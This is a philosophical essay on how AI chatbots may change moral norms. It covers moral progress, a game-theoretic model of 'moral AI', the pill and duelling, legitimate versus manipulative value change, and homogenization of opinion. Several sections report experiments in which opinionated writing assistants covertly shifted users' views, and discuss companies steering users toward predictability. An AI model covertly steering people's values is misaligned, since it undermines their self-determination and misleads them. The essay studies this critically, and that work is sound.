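Buchanan and Powell's definition mentions "valid" moral norms. A moral realist can take this literally, since she believes some norms are valid whatever anyone thinks of them. An antirealist denies that moral facts exist independently of people's minds, but she can still call the decline of slapping progress.

Most simply, she can mean that people now live up to values they already had. The parents in the example always thought it wrong to hurt someone needlessly, and have begun to apply this to their own children. Sauer suspects that most progress is like this and that people rarely discover new principles. She can also use Kitcher's idea that moral progress means solving problems, because a child's pain is a problem whether or not moral facts exist.

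She can make a more ambitious claim if she ties value to what people would want on reflection. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) gives the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette but also wants not to want it. On this view, norms improve when they come closer to what people want to want. For example, someone who enjoys feeling superior to foreigners may wish he didn't, and a norm against sneering at them then fits that wish better than his habits do.

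These deeper wishes can be bad too. Van de Poel discusses a proposal by the philosopher Graham Oddie, in which people who care about each other adjust their desires to take account of each other's until they all want the same things. If one member cares only about himself, everyone else may end up adjusting to him. Van de Poel concludes that values cannot be fully reduced to desires, and suggests treating them as beliefs about what is good, which people can be justified in changing after new experiences. This works well for technology, because people often learn what a device does to their lives only by living with it, but it leaves open what makes such a belief justified.

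Moral realists sometimes argue that societies have gradually converged on the same values and that moral facts best explain this. Sauer replies that there is no convergence to explain, because the evidence shows that people in different cultures and periods have agreed on basic values all along. Either way, future convergence would be weak evidence of moral truth if people reached it by consulting the same chatbot, because they would agree whether or not its answers were true.

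Suppose a society were content to beat its children, and would remain so after any amount of information and reflection. An antirealist can condemn that society and try to stop it, but she has to give up the claim that its members have overlooked a fact.

### An AI that enforces cooperation

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) presents a theoretical model of how AI could improve people's conduct while eroding their character, although the two usually go together. In the model, strangers meet in random pairs and play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The illustrative payoffs are 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

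Selfish people always defect, but conditional cooperators get 3 extra units of satisfaction from mutual cooperation. They value it at 6, more than the 5 they could get by defecting, so they cooperate if they think there is at least an even chance that the other person will. Nobody can see which type a stranger is. If fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, they don't trust strangers enough to cooperate, so everybody defects and gets 1.

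Now suppose that everyone acts through an AI agent. Ao and Wu call an agent "moral AI" if it can only cooperate. An unconstrained agent does whatever its user wants, and each player can see which kind the other has chosen. A conditional cooperator who chooses moral AI shows that she can't cheat, so other conditional cooperators will cooperate with her. When she meets one who would otherwise have defected, she gets 6 instead of 1. When she meets a selfish person, he cheats her and she gets 0 instead of 1. If nobody else uses moral AI yet, she does better on average by choosing it when conditional cooperators make up more than one sixth of the population.

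In general, let $T$ be the payoff for cheating a cooperator, $R$ the payoff for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $S$ for being cheated, and let $b$ be the extra satisfaction. The share of conditional cooperators needed for cooperation without AI is $\kappa$, and the share above which some of them adopt moral AI is $x^*$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P-S}{R+b-T+P-S}, \qquad x^* = \frac{P-S}{R+b-S}$$

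With these numbers, $\kappa$ is one half and $x^*$ is one sixth. Between these values, moral AI makes people cooperate who otherwise would not.

For example, if 40 per cent of the population are conditional cooperators, 70 per cent of them choose moral AI. The other 30 per cent keep the unconstrained kind but cooperate whenever they meet a user of moral AI. Selfish people never choose moral AI, because it would stop them from cheating. About 31 per cent of all choices are now cooperative, compared with none before. The average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.3 for conditional cooperators and to about 2.1 for selfish people.

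But selfish people have gained more than conditional cooperators. Ao and Wu assume that preferences spread when the people who hold them do well materially, as might happen if the young imitate the successful. Conditional cooperators therefore become rarer, and fewer of them find moral AI worth having. The conditional cooperators' share of the population falls from 40 per cent towards one sixth, where nobody uses moral AI and everybody defects, as they did at the start. Without AI, the share would have stayed at 40 per cent, because the two types earn the same when everybody defects.

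The early rise in cooperation counts as progress in Sauer's wide sense, and may even count in Buchanan and Powell's fullest sense, since people adopt moral AI because they value cooperating. So moral motives can produce a change that makes those same motives rarer. The model also gives a reason to doubt Sauer's view that moral progress takes place in institutions rather than in individual minds. Moral AI works as an institution in the model, but it lasts only while enough people have the preferences that make them want it.

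Ao and Wu show that the result can fail if people may refuse to deal with each other and refusing leaves them better off than being cheated but worse off than mutual cooperation. If everyone turns away partners whose AI could cheat, selfish people choose moral AI too, because otherwise nobody will deal with them. Everybody then cooperates and gets 3, so selfish preferences no longer have an advantage. This would suit Sauer, because the institution keeps conduct good without making anyone less selfish. But the right to refuse doesn't guarantee this outcome, because other patterns of behaviour are also stable, and selfish people still do better in some of them.

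Small imperfections change how far the share of conditional cooperators falls. If people can identify a stranger's AI only half the time, moral AI is less attractive and the share stops falling at one third. If moral AI instead fails to bind its user one time in ten, and the other person can't tell when, it is slightly more attractive and the share falls to about 15.5 per cent. Making AI agents easier to identify therefore lets the decline go further, even though it sounds like a safeguard.

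The model is purely mathematical and uses no data on real users. Each person's preferences stay fixed, and only the mix of people changes, perhaps over generations. Another important assumption is that strangers meet at random for a single encounter. Real people choose their friends and business partners and remember who cheated them, and Ao and Wu cite earlier work in which cooperative people do well because they mostly meet each other. The model is best read as a warning that better conduct alone doesn't prove moral progress in the fuller sense.

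### The contraceptive pill

People who judge a norm shift usually hold either the old norm or the new one, and each norm tends to look right by its own standards. The shift in norms around the contraceptive pill is a well-documented case.

The contraceptive pill became available in the Netherlands around 1963. Van de Poel draws on a Dutch history of its effects to explain why it mattered so much more than the condom, which had existed for centuries. Dutch doctors had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives because the available ones often failed, and they didn't want to contribute to more abortions. The pill was reliable, and a woman could take it at a different time from having sex, or for medical reasons, which made using it less of a taboo. By 1976, 40 per cent of Dutch women were on it. Many people's private views on sex had begun to change before the pill arrived, although the public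 norm had not.

Swierstra (2015) writes that contraception looked extremely suspect by the standards of the 1950s. It let women ignore the rules of chastity without the "punishment" of an unplanned pregnancy and public shame, and it let them escape a supposedly natural hierarchy between the sexes. Pessimists correctly predicted that women would use it this way. By the moral standards most people now hold, what looked like decay was emancipation, but those standards are themselves partly a result of contraception.

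Van de Poel does not say who is right. He lists four possible verdicts on a change of values: progress, regress, neutral change, and uncertainty about how to judge it. He also warns against inferring a change in what is morally acceptable from a change in people's views and desires. He sees no obvious factor that could have made the same sexual conduct wrong before the pill and acceptable after it.

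Sex outside marriage used to carry a serious risk of producing a child the parents could not support, and the contraceptive pill removed most of that risk. Someone with the values of 1955 could accept this as a reason to relax the rules for couples who used the pill, without changing her standards. She could not so easily accept the challenge to the hierarchy between the sexes, because it called her standards themselves into question. It therefore helps to separate the part of a norm shift that follows from new circumstances from the part that requires new standards, since only the second raises the problem of whose standards to use.

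Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists on either side of a scientific revolution partly disagree about what counts as a good solution, so neither side can prove its case in terms the other accepts. Some philosophers think moral revolutions are similar. A grandmother who slapped her children in 1950 may have called it discipline, while her granddaughter calls it child abuse, a category that only took its present form in the second half of the twentieth century. An argument that relies on the granddaughter's way of seeing the act won't convince someone who doesn't share it.

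One reply is that people don't judge norms by argument alone. They have bodies and needs, and can find that their lives go better under one set of norms than another, even if they can't prove it to a defender of the old set. They also learned many of their firmest moral convictions by being shown things as children, so a person who learns to see a slap as cruel without being argued into it isn't necessarily irrational. This makes progress across a moral revolution possible, but it doesn't help us recognise it, because people whose new moral perceptions are mistaken also feel that they have discovered something.

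### When the judges have changed too

Three philosophers have examined what happens when a change alters the preferences people use to judge it. All three wrote mainly about individuals, so their ideas need some adjustment to apply to a whole population.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster calls preferences adaptive if people have unconsciously adjusted them to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose that, once chatbots are common, friends no longer expect each other to answer the phone at night. A few years later, most people say they prefer to confide in a chatbot anyway. If they say so because nobody would pick up the phone, their approval is weak evidence that the new norm is better. One test is whether they would go back to calling friends if friends became available again. People who had merely adapted probably would,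 while people who had learned something about chatbots or friends might not.

Old norms can produce adaptive preferences too. A woman in 1955 who said she had never wanted a career may have adjusted to not being able to have one. Elster's idea can weaken the testimony of people on either side of a change, so it would be unfair to use it only against the side one already disagrees with.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul considers choices that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Her main everyday example is having a first child. Before the birth, a woman doesn't know what being a parent will be like for her, and afterwards she may judge by preferences she acquired as a parent. Paul concludes that she can't choose in the usual way, by imagining the outcomes and comparing their value, but she could still choose to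 find out what being a parent is like.

People who have lived with a new norm have an advantage in judging it because they know what that life is like. But they may have forgotten life under the old norm, and their children never knew it. Unlike an expectant mother, a society can have some people try the change first while others watch. The best witnesses would be people who had lived as adults under both norms, though they too may have adapted.

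Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to weigh the conflicting verdicts. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group who have to decide together. If $u_i$ is the value that self $i$ assigns to an option and $w_i$ is that self's weight, the option's overall value is

$$V = \sum_i w_i u_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Suppose people before the change rate the new norm at −4 relative to keeping the old norm about phoning friends, and people after the change rate it at +6. If both groups have equal weight, the average is +1. If the earlier people have 70 per cent of the weight, it is −1. The average becomes negative once their weight passes 60 per cent. The formula does not determine the weights, and Pettigrew allows considerable freedom in setting them.

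The choice is harder for societies. If every person counts equally, including people not yet born, those who grow up under the new norm will eventually outnumber those who remember the old one. Any lasting change would then pass if the people who grow up under it are content. A company could win the vote by producing enough people who approve of what it did. The method is more useful for showing how much a judgment depends on the weight given to each side. Anyone who calls the change in this example progress must give the earlier people less than 60 per cent of the weight, and should explain why.

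### Four combinations of approval

People can approve or disapprove of a change before it happens and approve or disapprove of it afterward, which gives four combinations. The pill is a real case, and the other examples are simplified or invented.

| By the earlier standards | By the later standards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| approve | approve | Neighbours agree that someone should check on old people who live alone, but forget. A chatbot reminds them, and they start doing it. |
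| disapprove | approve | After the pill, sex before marriage becomes widely accepted. |
| approve | disapprove | Employees welcome email on their phones, and later resent having to answer it at night. |
| disapprove | disapprove | Nobody likes machine-written condolence letters, but people send them because they believe that everybody else does. |

If people approve of a new norm both before and after adopting it, the change can't be the only source of their approval. This is the best evidence of progress that approval can provide, but it can still be misleading if both sets of standards ignore the same victims. For example, a town that shunned unmarried mothers might have approved, before and after, of a chatbot that helped it shun them more consistently.

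Disapproval both before and after a change is similarly strong evidence against it. In the condolence letters case, everyone would be happier if they knew what the others really thought. An exception is a norm of reporting fraudulent colleagues, which employees may dislike both before and after it spreads, even though it protects customers, who have no say. For both approval and disapproval, the first thing to check is whether the people who bear the costs are included.

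If people welcomed a change and then regretted it, they may have learned something from experience, as the employees with phones did. That is a reason to take their regret seriously, but it isn't conclusive, because later standards can be worse than earlier ones. For example, a country might welcome refugees out of generosity and turn against them after years of hostile propaganda.

The most difficult combination is disapproval followed by approval. The pill and the decline of slapping fit this pattern, but so does a population that a clever campaign has taught to love something bad. We therefore need other evidence to tell which changes are progress, such as how the people affected are doing, whether their approval would survive learning about the alternatives, and perhaps how they came to approve, which is a question about legitimate value change.

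### Judging without a fixed point

Most people know that moral norms will change again, and they might wonder what this means for them now. *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions* (Danaher and Hopster, 2022) distinguishes eight possible responses, which depend partly on how certain people are about the coming change and on whether they are asking what to believe or what to do.

Suppose a company is confident that in 30 years nearly everyone will approve of its chatbot's advice about friendship. It might argue that people should therefore accept the advice now. But if the chatbot is going to cause that approval, the forecast is no evidence that the advice is good. If nobody knows which way morality will move, there is a stronger case for acting on that uncertainty by making the change easy to undo. Van de Poel recommends designing technology flexibly because people may later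 learn that they had the wrong values in mind. Sauer thinks societies needn't know in advance whether a new norm is progress, since they can try it out on a small scale first.

Swierstra wants to avoid two mistakes in judging possible futures. Moral presentism favours today's morality over tomorrow's, which rules out our children knowing something we don't. Moral futurism does the reverse, which rules out their losing sight of something we see now. He regards both as forms of relativism. The usual alternative is to look for principles so basic that time doesn't affect them, but he rejects this foundationalism too, because he thinks it discourages curiosity and the willingness to learn.

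He suggests that people use conflicting moralities to question the prejudices in each. If the other morality doesn't exist yet, they can write detailed stories about life with the new technology and ask how the people in those stories would see the present. He compares this with raising an adolescent, where parents keep renegotiating the rules and never reach a final yes or no.

This only partly answers the relativist. People can learn from a clash of views without starting from a neutral standard, but Swierstra doesn't say how to distinguish learning from merely changing one's mind. A persuasive chatbot can also present someone with a conflicting perspective and change their view without teaching them anything.

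His approach works better for improving a judgment than for showing that it is correct. In the case of the pill, critics of the new morality can learn from its supporters that much of what looked like virtue was fear of pregnancy. Swierstra notes that one could argue chastity became a truly moral virtue only when women no longer had this fear. Supporters can also learn from the history that the pill hardly affected the Dutch abortion rate. Van de Poel's source attributes this to a further change in values: once people thought of pregnancy as something they could plan, they became less willing to accept an accidental one.

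## Does it matter how people came to change their norms?

People may approve of a new norm because they thought it over, or because somebody worked on them until they approved. Nora Ammann argues that this difference matters whatever the new norm is. She makes her case in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* and in a workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people want). She writes about values rather than norms in Bicchieri's sense, but her argument applies to norms with one adjustment.

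### Two ways to fall in love with jazz

Ammann starts from the premise that human values are malleable. People who face something new, such as a machine that writes condolence letters, have to form a value they did not have before. They also refine old values. Someone may begin by thinking that honesty means not saying false things, and later decide that it also rules out misleading people with true statements. Ammann counts this as a real change only if the person could have reached a different view, for instance that white lies are fine.

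Someone could object that only superficial values change. A man who wants a yellow box because he thinks it contains chocolates loses interest when he finds it empty, but he likes chocolate as much as before. Ammann replies that one can always invent a deeper value that stayed the same, so this theory would fit any change and therefore explains nothing. The dispute makes little difference for shared norms. If chatbots led a whole country to stop keeping promises, the people let down would not care whether anybody's deepest values had changed.

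Her next premise is that only some changes of value are legitimate. Daniel finds jazz dull but suspects that he is missing something his friend can hear. He spends weeks listening closely and comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Both end up with the same harmless taste, so the taste can't be what makes Elsa's story disturbing.

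Ammann explains the difference in terms of self-determination. Daniel chose to start, and at any point he could have slowed down, stopped or tried something else. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult then undermined her ability to change course. Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where a law's legitimacy depends on the procedure that produced it, even when an elected parliament passes a bad law or a dictator issues a good one.

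Ammann admits that this criterion leaves some cases open. In one, a recommendation system shows Finley many jazz videos, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed with jazz. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to explore jazz either, and the company designed the system to make money. She thinks this change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Most influence from chatbots probably looks more like Finley's case than Elsa's, so her criterion often won't settle the cases we most want to judge.

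The last premise is that AI systems can affect which changes occur, because they select what people read and can bias how they reflect towards one conclusion. Ammann concludes that developers have to avoid two risks, one of which is causing illegitimate change. A company that profits from predicting its customers benefits if they become more predictable. An assistant that orders someone's dinner, for example, would guess right more often if she came to want a burger and fries every night. This can happen without anyone intending it, but it isn't inevitable. Most current recommendation systems pick whatever is most likely to get the next click, and clickbait can make people less predictable.

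A developer can also do wrong by blocking legitimate changes in people's values. Ammann relies here on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of "value collapse". Once a school measures learning by grades, pupils and teachers focus on what grades capture and notice curiosity and wisdom less, so they are less likely to find out what grades leave out. Similarly, a chatbot that always gave advice about friendship by the standards of 2022 might stop people from working out better norms for a world with chatbots.

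Shared norms require an adjustment because one person can't reverse them alone. Daniel can stop listening to jazz whenever he likes, but an employee who regrets the norm of answering email at night can't end it herself, because her colleagues will still expect replies. A norm shift therefore seems legitimate only if the people who live under the new norm can find out what is changing, can object to it together, and have some prospect of reversing it.

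### Arguing with a chatbot and writing with one

Two experiments show AI changing people's minds by quite different processes. Neither measured a moral norm.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered evidence against that theory. A control group talked to the chatbot about something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. Someone who had rated their belief at 80 out of 100 would typically have dropped to about 64. Most participants still believed the theory afterwards, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*.

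Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, since published in *Science*, reports that the researchers applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that others had trouble reproducing some of the article's figures. The researchers told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that a new analysis upheld their findings. The corrected data, which they released in September 2026, include 2,044 believers in the main analyses and still give a reduction of about 20 per cent. The two-month follow-up covers only the smaller of the two studies, which had 748 participants after screening.

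Later experiments suggest that participants weren't simply deferring to a machine. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that such conversations also work when people think they are talking to a human. *Just the facts* varied the conversations with 1,297 participants in eight ways, and the effect persisted in most of them.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) studied a less open kind of influence in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. These participants expressed the assistant's opinion more often in their posts, as 500 independent judges confirmed, and their answers in a later survey shifted in the same direction.

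The conversations about conspiracies meet Ammann's criterion better than the writing assistant's suggestions do. The chatbot openly disagreed with the participants, who could dispute its evidence or look it up later. The writing assistant's suggestions also contained arguments, but they appeared as possible next words in the participant's own post, so the participant had no opponent to argue with. Still, offering evidence doesn't guarantee a legitimate process, since a chatbot can mislead people by choosing only the true facts that favour one side.

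### Do people notice, and do warnings help?

Sterling Williams-Ceci led a follow-up with Jakesch and several of the same colleagues, published in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those whose autocomplete favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote unaided. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. Attitudes moved even among the people, about 30 per cent, who accepted none of the suggestions, though they chose to refuse them and may differ from the rest in other ways.

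In the second experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions. Weeks later, participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with an assistant that leaned one way. Most of those who saw biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced and denied that it had influenced them. The researchers warned some of them about the bias beforehand and told others right afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift in opinions. The study covered only short-term effects, so the shift may have faded within days.

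People also misjudge such influence in simpler tasks. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, though both had influenced them equally. The players who picked up "mug" or "cup" from a chatbot also rarely noticed its vocabulary.

Warnings do work in some settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. ChatGPT argued for a view that most academic economists hold but the participants did not. It was less persuasive when the researchers had first warned participants that it was biased towards the other political party. Perhaps people can discount an opponent's arguments more easily than words they have just written themselves. But the two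 studies also used different topics and warnings, so the format may not explain the difference in results.

However, people can resist influence without determining their own values. The researchers had told ChatGPT to stay truthful, so the warning about party bias may have led some people to dismiss good arguments because of who seemed to be making them.

People who know about AI's influence don't always want to resist it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs about politics with and without AI. Readers thought the writers who used AI were more opinionated, more competent and more privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions, but still preferred the AI version when the researchers pointed them out. These writers arguably had self-determination, since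 they knew about the distortions and chose the AI text anyway. But if most writers make that choice, readers will misjudge what other people think, and beliefs about what others think help keep a norm in place.

### Honour, pistols and the pill

If legitimate change has to come from reflection, much of the moral change people admire looks illegitimate. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gives the example of duelling, which British gentlemen once used to defend their honour. Critics made moral arguments against duelling throughout its heyday, but they didn't stop it. On Appiah's account, it died out by the mid-nineteenth century partly because businessmen and tradesmen had taken it up, so it no longer marked anyone as a gentleman. Cartoonists in the popular press also made duellists look ridiculous.

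Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, add that weapons helped end duelling. Fencing took years of training, which aristocrats got in their youth and other men usually didn't. Pistols needed much less skill, so middle-class men could duel too. The historian Robert Shoemaker doubts this, because most duellists in his London records were still gentlemen. He thinks that ideas of honour became gentler and that the courts and newspapers gave men other ways to defend their reputations. Even on his account, arguments against duelling were only part of what ended it.

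Technology can also change what people stand to gain or lose by an action. Hopster and colleagues mention meat grown without animals, which could help people who already think factory farming is wrong but don't want to give up meat. The contraceptive pill lowered the risk of pregnancy from sex before marriage, and the share of Americans who thought such sex "not wrong at all" rose from 29 per cent in the early 1970s to 55 per cent in the 2010s.

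The philosopher Eric Schliesser argues more generally that moral progress mostly comes from collective action, prophecy, institutional change and the side effects of long-running patterns of behaviour. In the passage, quoted in Daily Nous' *Moral Progress & Moral Philosophers*, he was replying to Daniel Kelly and Evan Westra, who had written that improving the social world often means replacing harmful norms with better ones, and that people shouldn't dismiss a new norm just because it irritates them. One reader of the post pointed out that the two views are compatible, since a better norm can replace a worse one without anybody planning it. But if Schliesser is right about the causes, anyone who approves only of reasoned change would have to disapprove of most past moral progress.

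The best reply is that Ammann's criterion doesn't require a change to start with reasons. A woman who could get the pill had more options than before, and she could refuse it, discuss it or stop taking it. The cartoons put pressure on duellists, but they were public, so a duellist could see what the cartoonist was doing and answer back. These changes had non-rational causes, but people could still see and contest them, which Elsa could not do in her cult.

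In their reply, Hopster and colleagues also give a sensible verdict on a less admirable case, the adoption of the plough. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than farming with hoes and is harder to combine with childcare, so societies that adopted the plough tended to leave farming to men. Their descendants still have somewhat less equal gender norms, after allowing for many other differences. Nobody manipulated these societies, but Hopster and colleagues suggest that the plough gave men more economic power, and therefore more say over the rules. Women were then less able to change a norm that worked against them, which makes its persistence less legitimate.

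If we accept this reply, the criterion permits many of the changes chatbots might make to norms. A chatbot that makes apologies effortless changes people's incentives, much as the pill did. If people then stop expecting handwritten apologies, and could revive the custom if they missed it, critics would have no grounds to object to how the norm changed and would have to show that the result is worse.

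### Values that nobody chose

People often absorb the values of those around them without noticing. A child learns to whisper in a library long before she can justify the rule, and adults who move to a new office soon share its views on lateness. If unnoticed influence were always illegitimate, most of a person's upbringing would be illegitimate too. Ammann recognises this difficulty and says her account still has to be tested on parenting and education.

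Arguably, people don't need to notice an influence at the time, as long as they can notice it later and revise the norm. A teenager can ask why her family never talks about money, and she meets other families that do. Her parents also live under the norms they teach, and she can influence them. Chatbot users may have fewer places to encounter a different view if their friends, employer and newspaper have all consulted the same system, and the chatbot doesn't have to live with the norms it spreads.

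This distinguishes the typical cases, but some families and religious communities are as closed as any chatbot, and many users have friends who disagree with their chatbot. The experiments don't establish that AI is worse than other people. The warnings in the 2026 autocomplete study failed, but researchers would have to repeat it with a biased human co-author to find out whether AI was the problem. People might be just as unable to resist a colleague's influence.

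### A button for world peace

A change can also come about illegitimately and still be one that people would welcome after full reflection. Many people would press a button that magically made everyone peaceful, but Ammann concedes that her criterion would forbid pressing it unless everyone had some way to back out.

She accepts missing a few good changes for two reasons. First, we don't know what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and there may not be a single answer. Second, giving up on legitimacy could lead to much worse outcomes than missing those changes. Her position seems right as advice to companies. A company that claims to know what its users would want on reflection is judging its own case, and if they later approve, its chatbot may have produced that approval.

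People can also object to the process and be glad of the result. A patient whose surgeon operated without asking can be grateful for the cure and still have a serious complaint. Likewise, users could object to a company secretly influencing them, even if they came to like the resulting norm.

But someone else may have more at stake than the person whose values change. If a writing assistant covertly turned parents against hitting their children, the parents could fairly complain that it had undermined their self-determination, but their children would no longer be hit. It's hard to believe that the parents' complaint should always outweigh the benefit to the children. The legitimacy of how a norm changed therefore matters more when the norm mainly concerns the people who hold it, and less when it protects someone who has no say. Even then, a company that can persuade parents openly has no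 excuse for doing it in secret.

One proposed safeguard is to judge an AI system's actions by the values a person would have had without it. This uses the causal baseline as an evaluative baseline. A system that followed this rule could not win approval by changing people's standards, but it would also have no reason to help them reach better values they would not have reached without it. If the parents in the example would have kept hitting their children without the system, it would have no reason to help them change.

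### What developers tell their chatbots

In the constitution it published for its chatbot Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. It also asks Claude to be wary of reducing the world's diversity.

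The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering includes psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, and selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints. On contested questions, the assistant should by default describe the significant views fairly. This may preserve some variety of opinion, but millions of people who read the same fair summary could still take from it the same idea of which views are respectable.

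Anthropic's disclosure rule comes closest to a usable test in either document. It would rule out a writing assistant that secretly argues for one side, but allow a chatbot to say that it disagrees with a conspiracy theory and explain why. However, in the 2026 autocomplete study, writers' attitudes shifted just as much when they had been told about the bias as when they had not, so a company could disclose everything and still change its users' attitudes in a way they can't easily correct.

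Neither document offers a comparable test for a norm shift, which can happen without any hidden agenda. OpenAI presumably didn't intend to make podcasters say "delve". *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that even an assistant that avoids overt politics has to choose which framings, examples and arguments to present. A choice that might be easy to defend in a single conversation changes what people expect of one another when it is repeated across millions of conversations. Anthropic's request to be wary of homogenising people addresses this danger, but it doesn't specify how much variety should remain or how to measure it.

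Developers could test for self-determination more directly. They could record users' views on a moral question, let them work with the assistant for some months, and then show them how their views had changed and which way the assistant leaned. Users who had changed their views without meaning to should be able to return to their earlier ones. If most users kept their new views, the developers would still have to ask why, because people who had been convinced and people who could no longer return to their earlier views would give the same answers in a survey.

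## If everyone converges on better norms, is anything lost?

Nearly everyone now agrees that slavery is wrong, and the loss of variety in views about it does no harm. If a chatbot persuaded the last defenders of slavery to change their minds, the resulting homogenization would be a success. Convergence is also often the purpose of a convention, such as the rule that all drivers in a country keep to the same side of the road.

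John Stuart Mill, probably the best-known defender of variety in ways of life, accepted much of this. In *On Liberty* (1859), he expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improves, and he welcomed that. He thought people understand a truth less well once nobody challenges them to defend it, but he didn't think this outweighed the benefit of everyone accepting it.

The slavery example is persuasive partly because we already know which side was right. It is less clear whether a family should tell a relative that she is dying. Suppose some communities always tell her, while in others the children keep it from her so that she can live her last months as before. Then people everywhere start asking the same chatbot, which favours telling, and a generation later nearly every family tells. Suppose also that most patients are better off. We could still lose variety that is valued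 for its own sake, a way to find mistakes, or the evidence that agreement normally provides.

### What variety is good for

Many people would regret a world with only one way of mourning, cooking or telling a joke, even if it were a good way. This seems reasonable, but not all variety can have value, or the end of slavery would be a small loss too. More plausibly, variety has value only among acceptable options. Even then, it would be wrong to ask a community to keep a norm that makes its dying members miserable just to preserve variety. Variety for its own sake therefore matters more in language and customs than in norms that protect people.

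Mill's more important argument was that people learn what works from different "experiments of living". While some families tell the patient and others don't, a nurse who has worked with both can see how each approach turns out. Once every family tells, it is hard to discover that some patients did better without knowing. This is a loss even if telling is the better norm, because there may be an even better one, or telling may stop being the best when medicine changes.

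For some norms, though, the experiment would do too much harm. Nobody needs to keep slaves to find out whether slavery is wrong, and the people enslaved would suffer for whatever anyone learned. A society can also usually ban a practice and keep a variety of opinions about it by letting people argue for it.

### A hundred and one judges

People also treat agreement as evidence. If nearly everyone who has thought about whether families should tell concludes that they should, that is a reason to believe it. How strong a reason depends on how they reached their conclusions.

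Suppose 101 people judge the question independently, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. "Right" could simply mean that dying patients would endorse the answer if they knew how both approaches turn out. The chance that the majority is right is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98.$$

If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60 per cent of the time, about 61 of them are right on average, with a standard deviation of about five. The number rarely falls to 50 or below, so the majority is rarely wrong. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem. If all 101 instead copy a chatbot that is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time.

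The majority becomes less reliable long before everybody copies:

| People who copy the chatbot | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 of 101 | 98% |
| 11 | 91% |
| 21 | 71% |
| 31 | 61% |
| 101 | 60% |

The copiers all vote the same way, so if 21 people copy a wrong answer, 51 of the other 80 have to be right to outvote them, and on average only 48 are.

The chatbot may be a better judge than its users. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, everyone who copies it improves from 60 to 90 per cent, but the accuracy of the majority view falls from 98 to 90 per cent. Each family has a good reason to take the advice, but society becomes less likely to notice a mistake. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, cite work on algorithms with a similar result, in which the overall quality of decisions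 can fall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even the best one available.

For questions of degree, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) refers to Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem, under which the squared error of a group's average guess equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. Suppose the best time to tell a patient she is dying is ten weeks before her expected death, and two relatives guess six and twelve. Their average squared error is 10 and the variance is 9, so the squared error of their average guess, nine weeks, is 1. If a chatbot persuades both to say eight, their average squared error falls to 4, but the variance falls to 0, so the squared error of their average guess rises from 1 to 4.

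These calculations exaggerate what AI could take away, because people never formed their views independently of parents, clergy and newspapers. If the 101 people had instead followed 11 independent sources with roughly equal audiences, the majority would have been right about 75 per cent of the time. Replacing those sources with one chatbot that is right 60 per cent of the time would still be a loss, but a smaller one than the drop from 98 per cent to 60. A chatbot that is right 90 per cent of the time would be a clear gain.

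Independence also helps only if people do better than a coin toss. If each of the 101 people has a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time. A poll of slave owners about slavery would have been unreliable even if each had made up his own mind.

An observer can use the same numbers to work out how much she learns from agreement. If she starts with even odds that telling is right, each independent judge who favours telling multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Ten who agree raise them to about 58 to 1. If all ten took their answer from the same chatbot, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. So if AI produced the convergence, everyone's agreement is poor evidence that the new norm is better.

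### What researchers have measured

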